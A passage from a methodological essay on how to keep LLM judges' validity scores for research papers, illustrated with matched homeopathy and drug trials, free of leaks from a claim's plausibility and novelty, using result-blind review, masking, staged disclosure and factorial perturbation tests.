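4. Reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reopen the theory, hypotheses or methods, and the editor may not reject the paper over a new concern about the methods.

More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Papers reviewed this way report far fewer positive results. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons in psychology, by Scheel and colleagues, Toth and colleagues, and Schäfer and Schwarz. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) made a fourth comparison, using a parapsychology journal that had accepted some studies in advance since 1976.

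| Comparison | Positive results, planned in advance | Positive results, standard papers |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Wiseman and colleagues | 8.4% | 28.4% |

Scheel's and Wiseman's figures cover only Registered Reports. The other two also include studies whose authors filed a plan that no journal reviewed.

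The parapsychology figures are the most relevant to homeopathy, since most scientists find both kinds of claim hard to believe. If psychic abilities don't exist and the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of honest tests should come out positive. The 95% interval for the Registered Reports' 8.4% is 4.0% to 16.8%, so chance could explain their positive results but not those in the standard papers. However, the researchers chose which format to use, and the journal apparently kept no copies of the original plans, so nobody can check whether the studies followed them.

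The other comparisons have similar problems. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) points out that Scheel and colleagues didn't match the papers by journal or topic. O'Mahony matched each of 170 Registered Reports to two standard papers from the same journal and period, on the closest topics possible, and still found fewer supported hypotheses. But Chambers and Tzavella note that authors may save their riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, or that more careful authors may choose the format.

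More importantly for an LLM judge, the share of positive results could fall without any change in how reviewers judge methods, because Registered Reports also stop authors from leaving out failed studies or changing their hypotheses afterwards. Hiding the results from a judge doesn't prevent either practice.

*Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), a Center for Open Science study, used staged disclosure to collect direct ratings of quality. In it, 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparison papers, half of them by the same lead authors as the Registered Reports. The raters scored eight criteria after reading the introduction and methods, seven more after the results and discussion, and four after the title and abstract. Registered Reports had higher averages on all 19 criteria, with a large advantage in methodological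 rigour and only a slight one in novelty.

The raters scored the methods before they saw the results, so a preference for certain results can't explain the gap in rigour. But reviewers had a chance to improve the Registered Reports before data collection, and studies weren't randomly assigned to the formats. In *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek (2022) proposed a randomised trial to address this.

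Mahoney's experiment is still the closest human test of hiding results alone. Reviewers who saw no results rated the methods lower than reviewers who saw welcome results, and higher than those who saw unwelcome ones. *BMC Psychology* planned a larger test. Button, Clark and colleagues reported in *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* that, for 14 of the first 50 submissions, the authors had agreed to take part, but the feasibility study had no comparison group.

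### What researchers have hidden from LLM judges

Blinding an LLM judge usually means hiding who wrote the text. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 4 of 49 studies used blinding, to conceal which model had produced an answer, and 36 reported no protection against bias. The judges in *SGHA* (2026) scored research problems without being told which method had generated them. For peer review, *Prestige over merit* (2025) and *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) compared reviews written with and without the authors' identities shown.

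*SoundnessBench* removed the results from every proposal, so it can't show how much difference this made. Nobody seems to have compared an LLM judge's validity scores for the same paper with and without its results, or with and without the treatment's name, so hiding the conclusion is still untested for research review.

Experiments on other tasks show that removing information can help or hurt judges. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on datasets of AI answers that contain unsupported statements. In one test, judges working without the source text did better when the question was hidden too. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on good and bad answers) rose from 0.645 to 0.790, although the researchers had predicted a drop. Hiding the source hurt. Judges who saw it had an F1, which combines the share of errors they found with the share of their accusations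 that were right, of between 0.34 and 0.48, compared with about 0.2 for judges who didn't.

Logic puzzles are the easiest case for neutral labels. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs arguments about flowers and water with versions about X and Y, and trains small networks to make a model process the first kind more like the second. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, removed the content more completely. When the models disagreed about a syllogism, their system translated it into formal logic and checked the result with a program called Z3. On 960 syllogisms, this cut the content effect from 3.39 to 2.85 and raised accuracy by 0.9% to 94.3%. The translation failed about 22% of the time until they made the model reply in a fixed format.

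A syllogism loses nothing relevant when "flowers" becomes "X", but a trial's validity can depend on what is in the tablet.

### Withholding the results of the homeopathic trial

When the results are hidden, the judge reads that researchers will randomly assign 240 patients to a homeopathic tablet or a placebo. It can no longer treat a surprising positive result as evidence of a hidden flaw.

The judge still knows that the treatment is homeopathic, though, and hiding the results might make that knowledge matter more. In a survey reported in *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias*, one academic worried that editors deciding without results would accept "safe bets" and avoid "long shots". Editors might reject a homeopathic trial because it's a long shot, but the judge shouldn't lower its validity score for that reason.

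Withholding the whole results section also removes facts that the validity rubric needs. The judge can't tell whether 5% or 35% of an arm dropped out, whether the analysis included all 240 patients, or whether the conclusion goes beyond the data. It's better to remove the effect and the conclusion but keep the number of patients at each stage. The judge can then answer the first two questions right away, and the third once it sees the results and conclusion.

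Another problem is that the authors knew the results when they wrote the methods section. In the flawed trial, they could describe an outcome they picked afterwards as the one they had planned. To catch this, the judge needs the trial's registration, a public record of the plan. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) presents an LLM system that reads the registration and protocol alongside the paper. Selective reporting was among the problems the system found most often. If the treatment is also hidden, its name has to be removed from these documents too, and the judge shouldn't have a search tool that could look up the registration number.

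### Calling the tablet "Treatment A"

Of these designs, only a neutral label can make the reports of the two sound trials identical. The judge reads in both that patients received Treatment A or a matching placebo, and has no obvious reason to score them differently.

In a real report, the treatment is harder to hide. A description of repeated dilution reveals it, as does a reference list full of homeopathy journals. In some homeopathic trials, a practitioner interviews each patient at length and chooses among many remedies, and renaming the treatment can't disguise that. Theories can be even harder to hide. Replacing "telepathy" with "Factor T" in Koehler's invented report wouldn't help, because the experiment would still have a sender in one room and a receiver in another.

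Models are also good at guessing hidden information. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave LLMs only the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training, with five experts in the field as candidate authors. The models narrowed down the authorship more efficiently than humans did, even without clues from style or citations. A treatment should usually be easier to guess than an author, because the methods section has to describe how patients took it.

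The judge may also remember a published trial from its training data, and the number of patients and the dates could be enough to identify it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* reduced this risk by using conference submissions from after its models' training cutoff. The risk is similarly reduced for a journal reviewing new manuscripts, but not for someone scoring the existing literature.

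With partial masking, a low average penalty can hide a large penalty for some authors. Suppose a judge deducts two points whenever it recognises that a report is about homeopathy, and masking reduces recognition to 30% of these reports. The average penalty falls to 0.6 points, but 30% of the reports still lose the full two points.

Even perfect masking would remove information the judge needs. Suppose the established drug causes tingling in half of the patients who take it, and 5% of those on the placebo also report tingling. Patients who guess their treatment from the tingling alone will be right 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The trial is nominally double-blind, but many patients on the drug know they are taking it. The homeopathic tablet has no such side effect, so its trial would be better blinded, but a judge shown only "Treatment A" can't detect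 this difference.

One solution is to add the side effects to the masked report, but both "causes tingling" and "has no known side effects" are clues to what was masked. It is safer to have the judge check whether the researchers asked patients which treatment they thought they were getting, and leave the side effects for a later stage.

### Fixing the score before revealing the claim

With staged disclosure, the judge can use such facts without letting them affect its first score. For the trial rubric, the procedure could work as follows.

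1. *Prepare a masked copy.* One call copies the methods, the registered plan and the number of patients at each stage. It replaces the treatment's name with "Treatment A" and leaves out the effect, conclusion, title, authors and references. A program compares the copy with the original, so that the call can't reword anything else.
2. *Score the masked copy.* The first validity call answers the rubric's questions with quoted passages. It answers "withheld" if it would need the hidden parts, which is different from "not reported", and gives a provisional level based on the other answers.
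3. *Store the answers.* A program saves them before any validity call sees the full report.
4. *Test the mask.* A separate call reads the masked copy and guesses what Treatment A is. If it guesses correctly, the first score may not have been blind.
5. *Reveal everything.* The second validity call gets the full report and the stored answers. It answers the "withheld" questions first.
6. *Revise only for a specific flaw.* To lower any other answer, the second call must name the question, cite a passage or a documented fact about the treatment, and explain how the flaw could have biased the result. The flaw must also count against any other treatment with the same property. To raise an answer, the call must cite a passage showing that the first one was wrong.
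7. *Report both levels.* A program works out the final level from the revised answers, and readers can see what changed and why.

Under these rules, patient numbers that don't add up are a valid reason to revise, but the objection that "nothing this dilute can work" is not. The table shows the outcome for the four trials if the drug causes tingling as described above.

| Trial | First level | Valid reason to revise | Final level |
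|---|---|---|---|
| Homeopathic dilution, sound design | 5 | None | 5 |
| Established drug, sound design | 5 | Tingling reveals the treatment | 3 |
| Homeopathic dilution, flawed design | 2 | None | 2 |
| Established drug, flawed design | 2 | None | 2 |

The drug trial scores lower than the homeopathic one, although the drug trial's claim is far more likely to be true. Earlier comparisons treated the two sound trials as equally valid, which is correct only if the drug has no side effect that patients would notice. A drop to 3 may be too harsh for partly broken blinding, but that is a weakness of the level rule.

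The second call can still be unfair if the model searches harder for flaws in a trial it rates as implausible, as Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done with results they disliked. Giving it a fixed list of questions about side effects, taste, inconsistent totals and departures from the registered plan would help. Showing it the stored answers is also risky, because it may then be less likely to correct a real mistake.

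Human versions of the procedure have stricter rules. At *BMC Psychology*, reviewers could reverse an acceptance only if the results and discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without justification. Under Registered Reports, reviewers can't reopen the methods at all. That rule is reasonable for a Registered Report because its reviewers would have known the treatment from the start and could have raised the tingling before the trial began. A judge that scored "Treatment A" couldn't have raised it, so under the same rule the drug trial would keep its score of 5.

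## Testing a rubric for leaks

Anyone who runs an LLM judge can test it for leaks before relying on its scores by changing one quality of a text, leaving the others alone, and seeing which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran a large early test of this kind on short texts (NLG stands for natural language generation).

### Eighteen ways to damage a summary

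Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables, and made 18 damaged versions of each. Each kind of damage was meant to lower the scores on some of 11 criteria and leave the rest unchanged. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower a summary's score for grammaticality but not for informativeness. The judges scored each version from 1 to 5 on one criterion at a time, and each score was the average of ten calls. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell for four kinds of damage.

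| Damage | Fall in a score that should drop | Fall in a score that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality, 3.65 | Coherence, 1.16 |
| Facts that contradict the source | Non-contradiction, 3.68 | Grammaticality, 2.78 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence, 0.15 | Grammaticality, 0.17 |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness, 0.11 | Grammaticality, 0.02 |

GPT-3.5 leaked by lowering the grammar scores of summaries that had only factual errors. It also barely detected missing or out-of-order sentences. GPT-4 detected more of the damage it should have, but it leaked more. Prometheus, a small open model trained for judging, did worst on both counts and barely distinguished between the criteria.

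These models date from 2023, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but Hu and colleagues' findings on remedies may last longer. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour, and its scores fell in much the same way when the prompt named no criterion. The judge seems to have applied the same general standard of quality whatever it was asked to score. Telling judges to rely only on the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements, so the "ignore" instructions in the trial rubric may not help much.

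Forty annotators checked whether the damage affected each criterion as intended. When they had detailed definitions, their majority view matched the researchers' expectations for 94.4% of the combinations of damage and criterion. However, they checked only four of the 1,000 texts, and GPT-4 had written most of the damaged versions, so some may have had unintended faults.

Some of the same researchers repeated a version of the test in *Themis* (2024). Scores that should have stayed about the same changed on average by 0.98 points for GPT-4, 1.27 for Prometheus and 0.79 for Themis, their own judging model.

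Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, applied the test to research papers. GPT-4o reviewed 508 accepted ICLR papers before and after edits to their contribution, soundness or presentation. Removing key details of the methods lowered the presentation score but had no significant effect on the soundness score. Li and colleagues conclude that the model mistook a flaw in soundness for one in presentation. But the average fall in presentation rounds to 0.00 on a four-point scale, so the more serious problem is that the soundness score showed no significant change.

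None of these tests varied how believable a paper's claim was, so a test for leaks from plausibility needs new materials.

### The four trials as a test

The four migraine trials form a factorial design, combining two levels of soundness with two levels of plausibility. The test uses four versions of one report, changing only the sentences that have to differ. The sound and flawed versions differ in blinding, choice of outcome and dropouts, and the drug and homeopathic versions differ only in the treatment. The reported effect is the same in all four.

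Swapping the treatment must not change the trial's validity. A drug that causes tingling would weaken the blinding, so the test should either use a drug with no noticeable side effects or state in every double-blind version that patients guessed their treatment no better than chance. The swap should also change the claim's plausibility a lot, which experts can confirm by estimating the prior probability of each claim.

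Measuring how much a neutral change moves the score provides a baseline. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made some edits that damaged a paper's logic and others that only altered its spelling, layout or use of the passive. For the migraine trials, the neutral version could replace the drug with another that is equally well established. If that swap moves the validity score by 0.3 points, a 0.3-point gap between the drug and the homeopathic dilution is not evidence of a leak.

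Suppose a judge scores many sets of four reports for validity on a ten-point scale, with these average results. The numbers are invented.

| Invented mean validity score | Established drug | Homeopathic dilution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound design | 8.2 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Flawed design | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 4.1 | 3.3 | |

Three quantities summarise the table:

effect of soundness = ½ × (4.1 + 3.3) = 3.7

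leak from plausibility = ½ × (1.3 + 0.5) = 0.9

interaction = 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8

The judge is supposed to measure the *effect of soundness*. That effect is 3.7 points here, so this judge clearly distinguishes the sound trials from the flawed ones.

The *leak from plausibility* should be zero. Here, swapping an established drug for a homeopathic dilution lowers a trial's score by 0.9 points on average, about a quarter of the drop from the flawed design.

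The *interaction* shows that the leak is larger for sound trials than for flawed ones. The homeopathic dilution lowers a sound trial's validity score by 1.3 points and a flawed trial's by only 0.5. If a journal requires a validity score of at least 7, the average sound drug trial passes and the average sound homeopathic trial fails, although their methods are identical. The average leak of 0.9 understates this problem, so the gap for sound trials is worth reporting separately.

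The interaction also means that the judge scores sound trials 4.1 points higher than flawed ones when they test the drug, but only 3.3 points higher when they test the homeopathic dilution. With no interaction, disbelief would have lowered all the homeopathic scores by the same amount. But an interaction can also come from the scale. If the flawed drug trials had scored close to the minimum, the judge would have had little room to score the flawed homeopathic ones lower.

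Homeopathy differs from an established drug in more than plausibility. A judge might associate it with poor research, or have learned from its training data that people mock it. A test that uses only homeopathy can't show whether plausibility is leaking into the other scores or the judge is prejudiced against homeopathy in particular, so the test set should include several kinds of implausible treatment.

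### Adding novelty

To find out whether novelty leaks too, the test needs new and old treatments at each level of plausibility.

| | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Established drug | The same drug in slow-release form |
| Implausible | Homeopathic dilution | Sugar tablet stored overnight beside the drug |

Each of the four treatments has one sound trial and one flawed trial, which makes eight reports. The leak from novelty into validity is the average validity score of the four reports on new treatments minus that of the four reports on old ones. Without the implausible new treatment, the test couldn't separate the effect of novelty on the score from the effect of plausibility.

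The same eight reports can test the other judges. Each judge gets its usual input, so the novelty judge also gets earlier papers and the plausibility judge doesn't get the results.

| Score | Sound or flawed design | Plausible or implausible claim | New or old claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Large effect | None | None |
| Prior plausibility | None | Large effect | None |
| Novelty | None | None | Large effect |

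An old claim often has a track record, which can properly change its prior. The test should therefore use old and new treatments to which experts assign similar priors. Otherwise, the plausibility judge will seem to be influenced by novelty when it is only using the evidence.

### How many trials and how many calls

The test needs many base trials, covering different illnesses, treatments and flaws, because a quirk of wording in a single set of reports could cause the whole gap. The leak for each base trial is the average of its two gaps, and the overall leak is the average across trials.

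Let *n* be the number of base trials, *k* the number of calls for each report, τ the standard deviation of the true leak from one trial to another, and σ the standard deviation of a score when the same call is repeated. Then

standard error of the leak = √((τ² + σ²/k) / n)

Repeated calls reduce only the second part. For illustration, let τ be 1 point and σ be 1.2. Each of the three designs in the table uses 600 calls to score four versions of every trial.

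| Base trials | Calls per report | 95% interval around the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | ± 0.42 |
| 75 | 2 | ± 0.30 |
| 150 | 1 | ± 0.25 |

New trials are therefore a better use of calls than repeats, as long as someone can write and check that many. Two calls per report are a reasonable compromise, because they also provide an estimate of σ.

Estimating the interaction takes more data than estimating the leak. The interaction is the difference between two gaps and the leak is their average, so random variation between calls affects the interaction twice as much.

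Using the same 30 trials for all four versions also matters, because it cancels out ordinary differences between trials. If each version came from a different set of 30 trials, and those differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval in the table's first row would widen from ± 0.42 to about ± 0.77.

The interval must treat each base trial as one observation. Twenty calls on the same four reports measure those reports precisely but give little information about others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) handled a similar problem in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Several of their edited pairs shared a base sentence, so they resampled the base sentences instead of the pairs. For the migraine test, a program would draw whole base trials at random with replacement, recalculate the leak, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

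A small test can miss a large leak, so a leak that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Showing that it is small requires the whole confidence interval to lie within a limit chosen beforehand. Li and colleagues used this approach, but they allowed their criterion scores to move by up to 0.5 points on a scale of only 1 to 4, so a judge with a leak of 0.4 points could have passed.

With a limit of 0.5 on the ten-point scale and five calls per report, 30 trials would be too few, because a judge would pass only if its measured leak were below 0.08. With 100 trials, the interval narrows to about ±0.23, so a judge could pass with a measured leak of up to 0.27.

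### Why a pile of real papers can't settle it

It would be much easier to check whether the judge's validity and plausibility scores correlate across a few hundred published trials. But trials of implausible treatments may really be worse designed on average, and nobody knows how much of the correlation would reflect this real difference (true halo) rather than a leak.

As with the finance papers, a correlation of zero isn't reassuring either. Suppose editors demand better methods for surprising claims, so that validity and plausibility correlate at −0.3 among the papers they publish. If the judge's validity score rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of plausibility, the leak exactly cancels the real relationship:

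correlation = (−0.3 + 0.3) / √(1 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3²) = 0

The judge's validity scores appear unrelated to plausibility even though plausibility affects them. The factorial test avoids this problem because its author assigns designs to claims and uses each pairing equally often.

### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Correlations are more informative if a second method has measured the same qualities. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, which shows the correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Scores for one trait should agree across methods (*convergent validity*), and scores for different traits should agree less (*discriminant validity*). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a problem of discriminant validity in LLM judges, which tend to confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

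Here is an invented matrix in which an LLM judge and a panel of experts score the same papers. The figures in brackets are *reliabilities*, the correlations between two rounds of the same measurement.

| | Judge, validity | Judge, plausibility | Experts, validity | Experts, plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, validity | (0.80) | | | |
| Judge, plausibility | 0.45 | (0.70) | | |
| Experts, validity | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0.65) | |
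| Experts, plausibility | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0.75) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's main comparisons. The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the matrix, as they are here. The correlation between the judge's and experts' validity scores should be higher than the correlations between one side's validity scores and the other side's plausibility scores. Here it is 0.40, compared with 0.20 and 0.30.

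The 0.40 correlation between the judge's and the experts' validity scores should also be higher than the correlation between different traits scored by the same method. But the judge's validity and plausibility scores correlate at 0.45, which would be a reason to suspect a halo effect.

The matrix can't detect a bias that the experts share with the judge. With homeopathy, if the experts also mark down the methods of trials they don't believe, the 0.40 will rise and the shared error will look like agreement about validity. A second LLM is an even weaker check than the experts, because it may have learned the same biases as the judge. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which uses such a matrix to study models' personality questionnaires, treats human ratings of the models' behaviour as the main standard and LLM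 judges' ratings as secondary.

### Noise can look like separation

Random error makes any two scores correlate less. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second)

For the judge in the matrix, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.60. Without random error, its validity and plausibility scores would correlate more strongly than the observed 0.45.

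A lower correlation between the two scores doesn't by itself show that a new prompt separates the criteria better, because noisier scores also correlate less. Suppose the correlation falls from 0.45 to 0.30 after a prompt change, and both reliabilities fall to 0.5. The corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.5), which is still 0.60, so the judge has become noisier but no better at separating the criteria. Lower reliability could also explain some of the fall in residual halo from separate calls.

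Having the judge score the same papers twice gives an estimate of each score's reliability. Averaging scores from several calls removes much of the noise, and four calls would raise reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, which often isn't true when one call produces both. Lenient scoring in that call can raise both scores. It's safer to correlate the validity scores from one call with the plausibility scores from another before applying the formula. In small samples the corrected correlation is unstable and can exceed 1.

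Noise is less of a problem for the factorial test. Random errors widen the interval around the estimated leak, but they don't usually shrink the estimate towards zero, as they do with a correlation.

### A judge that misses the flaws

An instruction to ignore plausibility can also stop a judge from telling sound trials from flawed ones, and the factorial test would detect this. For example, the invented judge's averages might become 6.1 for sound drug trials and 6.0 for sound homeopathic trials, with 5.8 and 5.7 for the flawed ones. The leak would then fall from 0.9 to 0.1, but the effect of soundness would also fall, from 3.7 to 0.3.

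Chen and colleagues point out that a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass any test for bias, because harmless edits never change its verdict, even though that verdict doesn't depend on what it is judging. They tested seven real judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, using edits that made the claim stronger or broader and edits that left its meaning alone. They set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges then kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on only 56.1% of those edits.

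Reviewing systems often miss flaws as well. Dycke and Gurevych found that breaking the link between a paper's results and its conclusions had no significant effect on automatic reviews. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested newer systems on 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers, and the best system mentioned the planted error in 27% of its reviews. Models tested on *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into machine-learning papers, identified at most 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper.

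*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports better results. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. These studies used different papers and errors, so we can't treat the figures as a trend.

A judge can also reach a high detection rate by objecting to everything. With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught 66 of Litvak's errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were justified. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that a prompt focused on verification raised two models' detection of planted errors from 12.1% to 22.2%, but such a gain is useful only if false alarms don't rise as much.

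The matched trials make false alarms easy to count. A judge that marks a flawed trial as unblinded has found the planted flaw, but marking the sound version as unblinded is a false alarm. A judge that finds 90% of the planted flaws and raises false alarms on 60% of the sound versions has a d′ (the measure of discrimination used earlier) of only about 1.0. One with rates of 80% and 5% has a d′ of about 2.5, although it catches fewer flaws.

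### Planting flaws that are real and hard enough

The flawed migraine trial has three serious faults, so a judge could give it a low score after noticing only one. The test should also include trials with a single flaw and trials with milder ones, such as 15% dropout in one arm. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that models found nearly all of them, and creating harder errors often required deleting text. Every system missed the same seven errors in the final set, and all seven were omissions. For the trial rubric, someone could delete the sentence about when the researchers chose the outcome and check that the judge answers "not reported".

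A test for overclaiming needs two kinds of planted flaw, claims that are too broad and claims that are too confident. The judges in Chen and colleagues' study noticed 38.3% of edits that widened a claim, for instance to a larger population, but only 26.2% of edits that made a claim more confident. They noticed 21.0% of edits that only removed a hedge such as "may". The rubric's question about whether the conclusion stays within the outcome and patients studied covers only breadth, so judges using it could miss "proves" where the data support "suggests".

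People should check the planted flaws without knowing which version is the original. In *Tampered ML* (2026), readers compare two designs for a machine-learning experiment and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid.

Edits meant to be harmless need checking too. Chen and colleagues had three annotators label every edit, and kept only 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless. The annotators couldn't agree on whether adding padding or elaboration left a claim unchanged, so the researchers excluded both kinds.

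### What a judge should pass

It is best to set the pass marks before running the test. The pass marks below are examples, and the right ones depend on what the scores are for. The results are for the original invented judge, assuming 30 base trials and five calls per report.

| Check | Example threshold | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finds planted flaws | Flags at least 80% of them, with false alarms on at most 10% of sound versions | Unknown from mean scores |
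| Separates sound from flawed trials | Interval for the effect of soundness lies above 2 points | Passes, at about 3.3 to 4.1 |
| Ignores plausibility | Interval for the leak lies within ± 0.5 | Fails, at about 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Ignores novelty | Interval for the leak lies within ± 0.5 | Not tested |
| Uses the criterion | Verdict reverses when the criterion does | Not tested |

The flaw check needs more than a few errors. If a judge finds 40 out of 50, its detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

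The last check is to reverse the meaning of the criteria and leave the answers being judged unchanged, which should flip the verdict every time. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 medical conversations, the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. In the trial rubric, "were patients unaware of their treatment?" could become "did patients know their treatment?". A judge that gives the same answer to both questions is probably responding to its general impression of the trial.

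If a judge fails, the remedies already discussed apply, such as using separate calls, hiding conclusions or clarifying criteria. Each attempt needs testing on fresh trials, because someone who tries ten prompts on the same 30 trials and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck.

A result applies only to the model and prompt tested. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that restructuring a prompt, for example by reordering its rubric, in effect creates a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. The model can also change while the prompt stays the same. Litvak lists the dates of all runs because providers update some models without renaming them, and the two commercial reviewing tools gave no version number.

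It helps to keep a small private set of trials and score it, say, every month. If the scores change by more than they normally vary between repeated calls, or the provider announces a new version, it's time to run the whole test again. Running the old and new versions on the same base trials makes the comparison more precise, but this has to be done before the old version is withdrawn.
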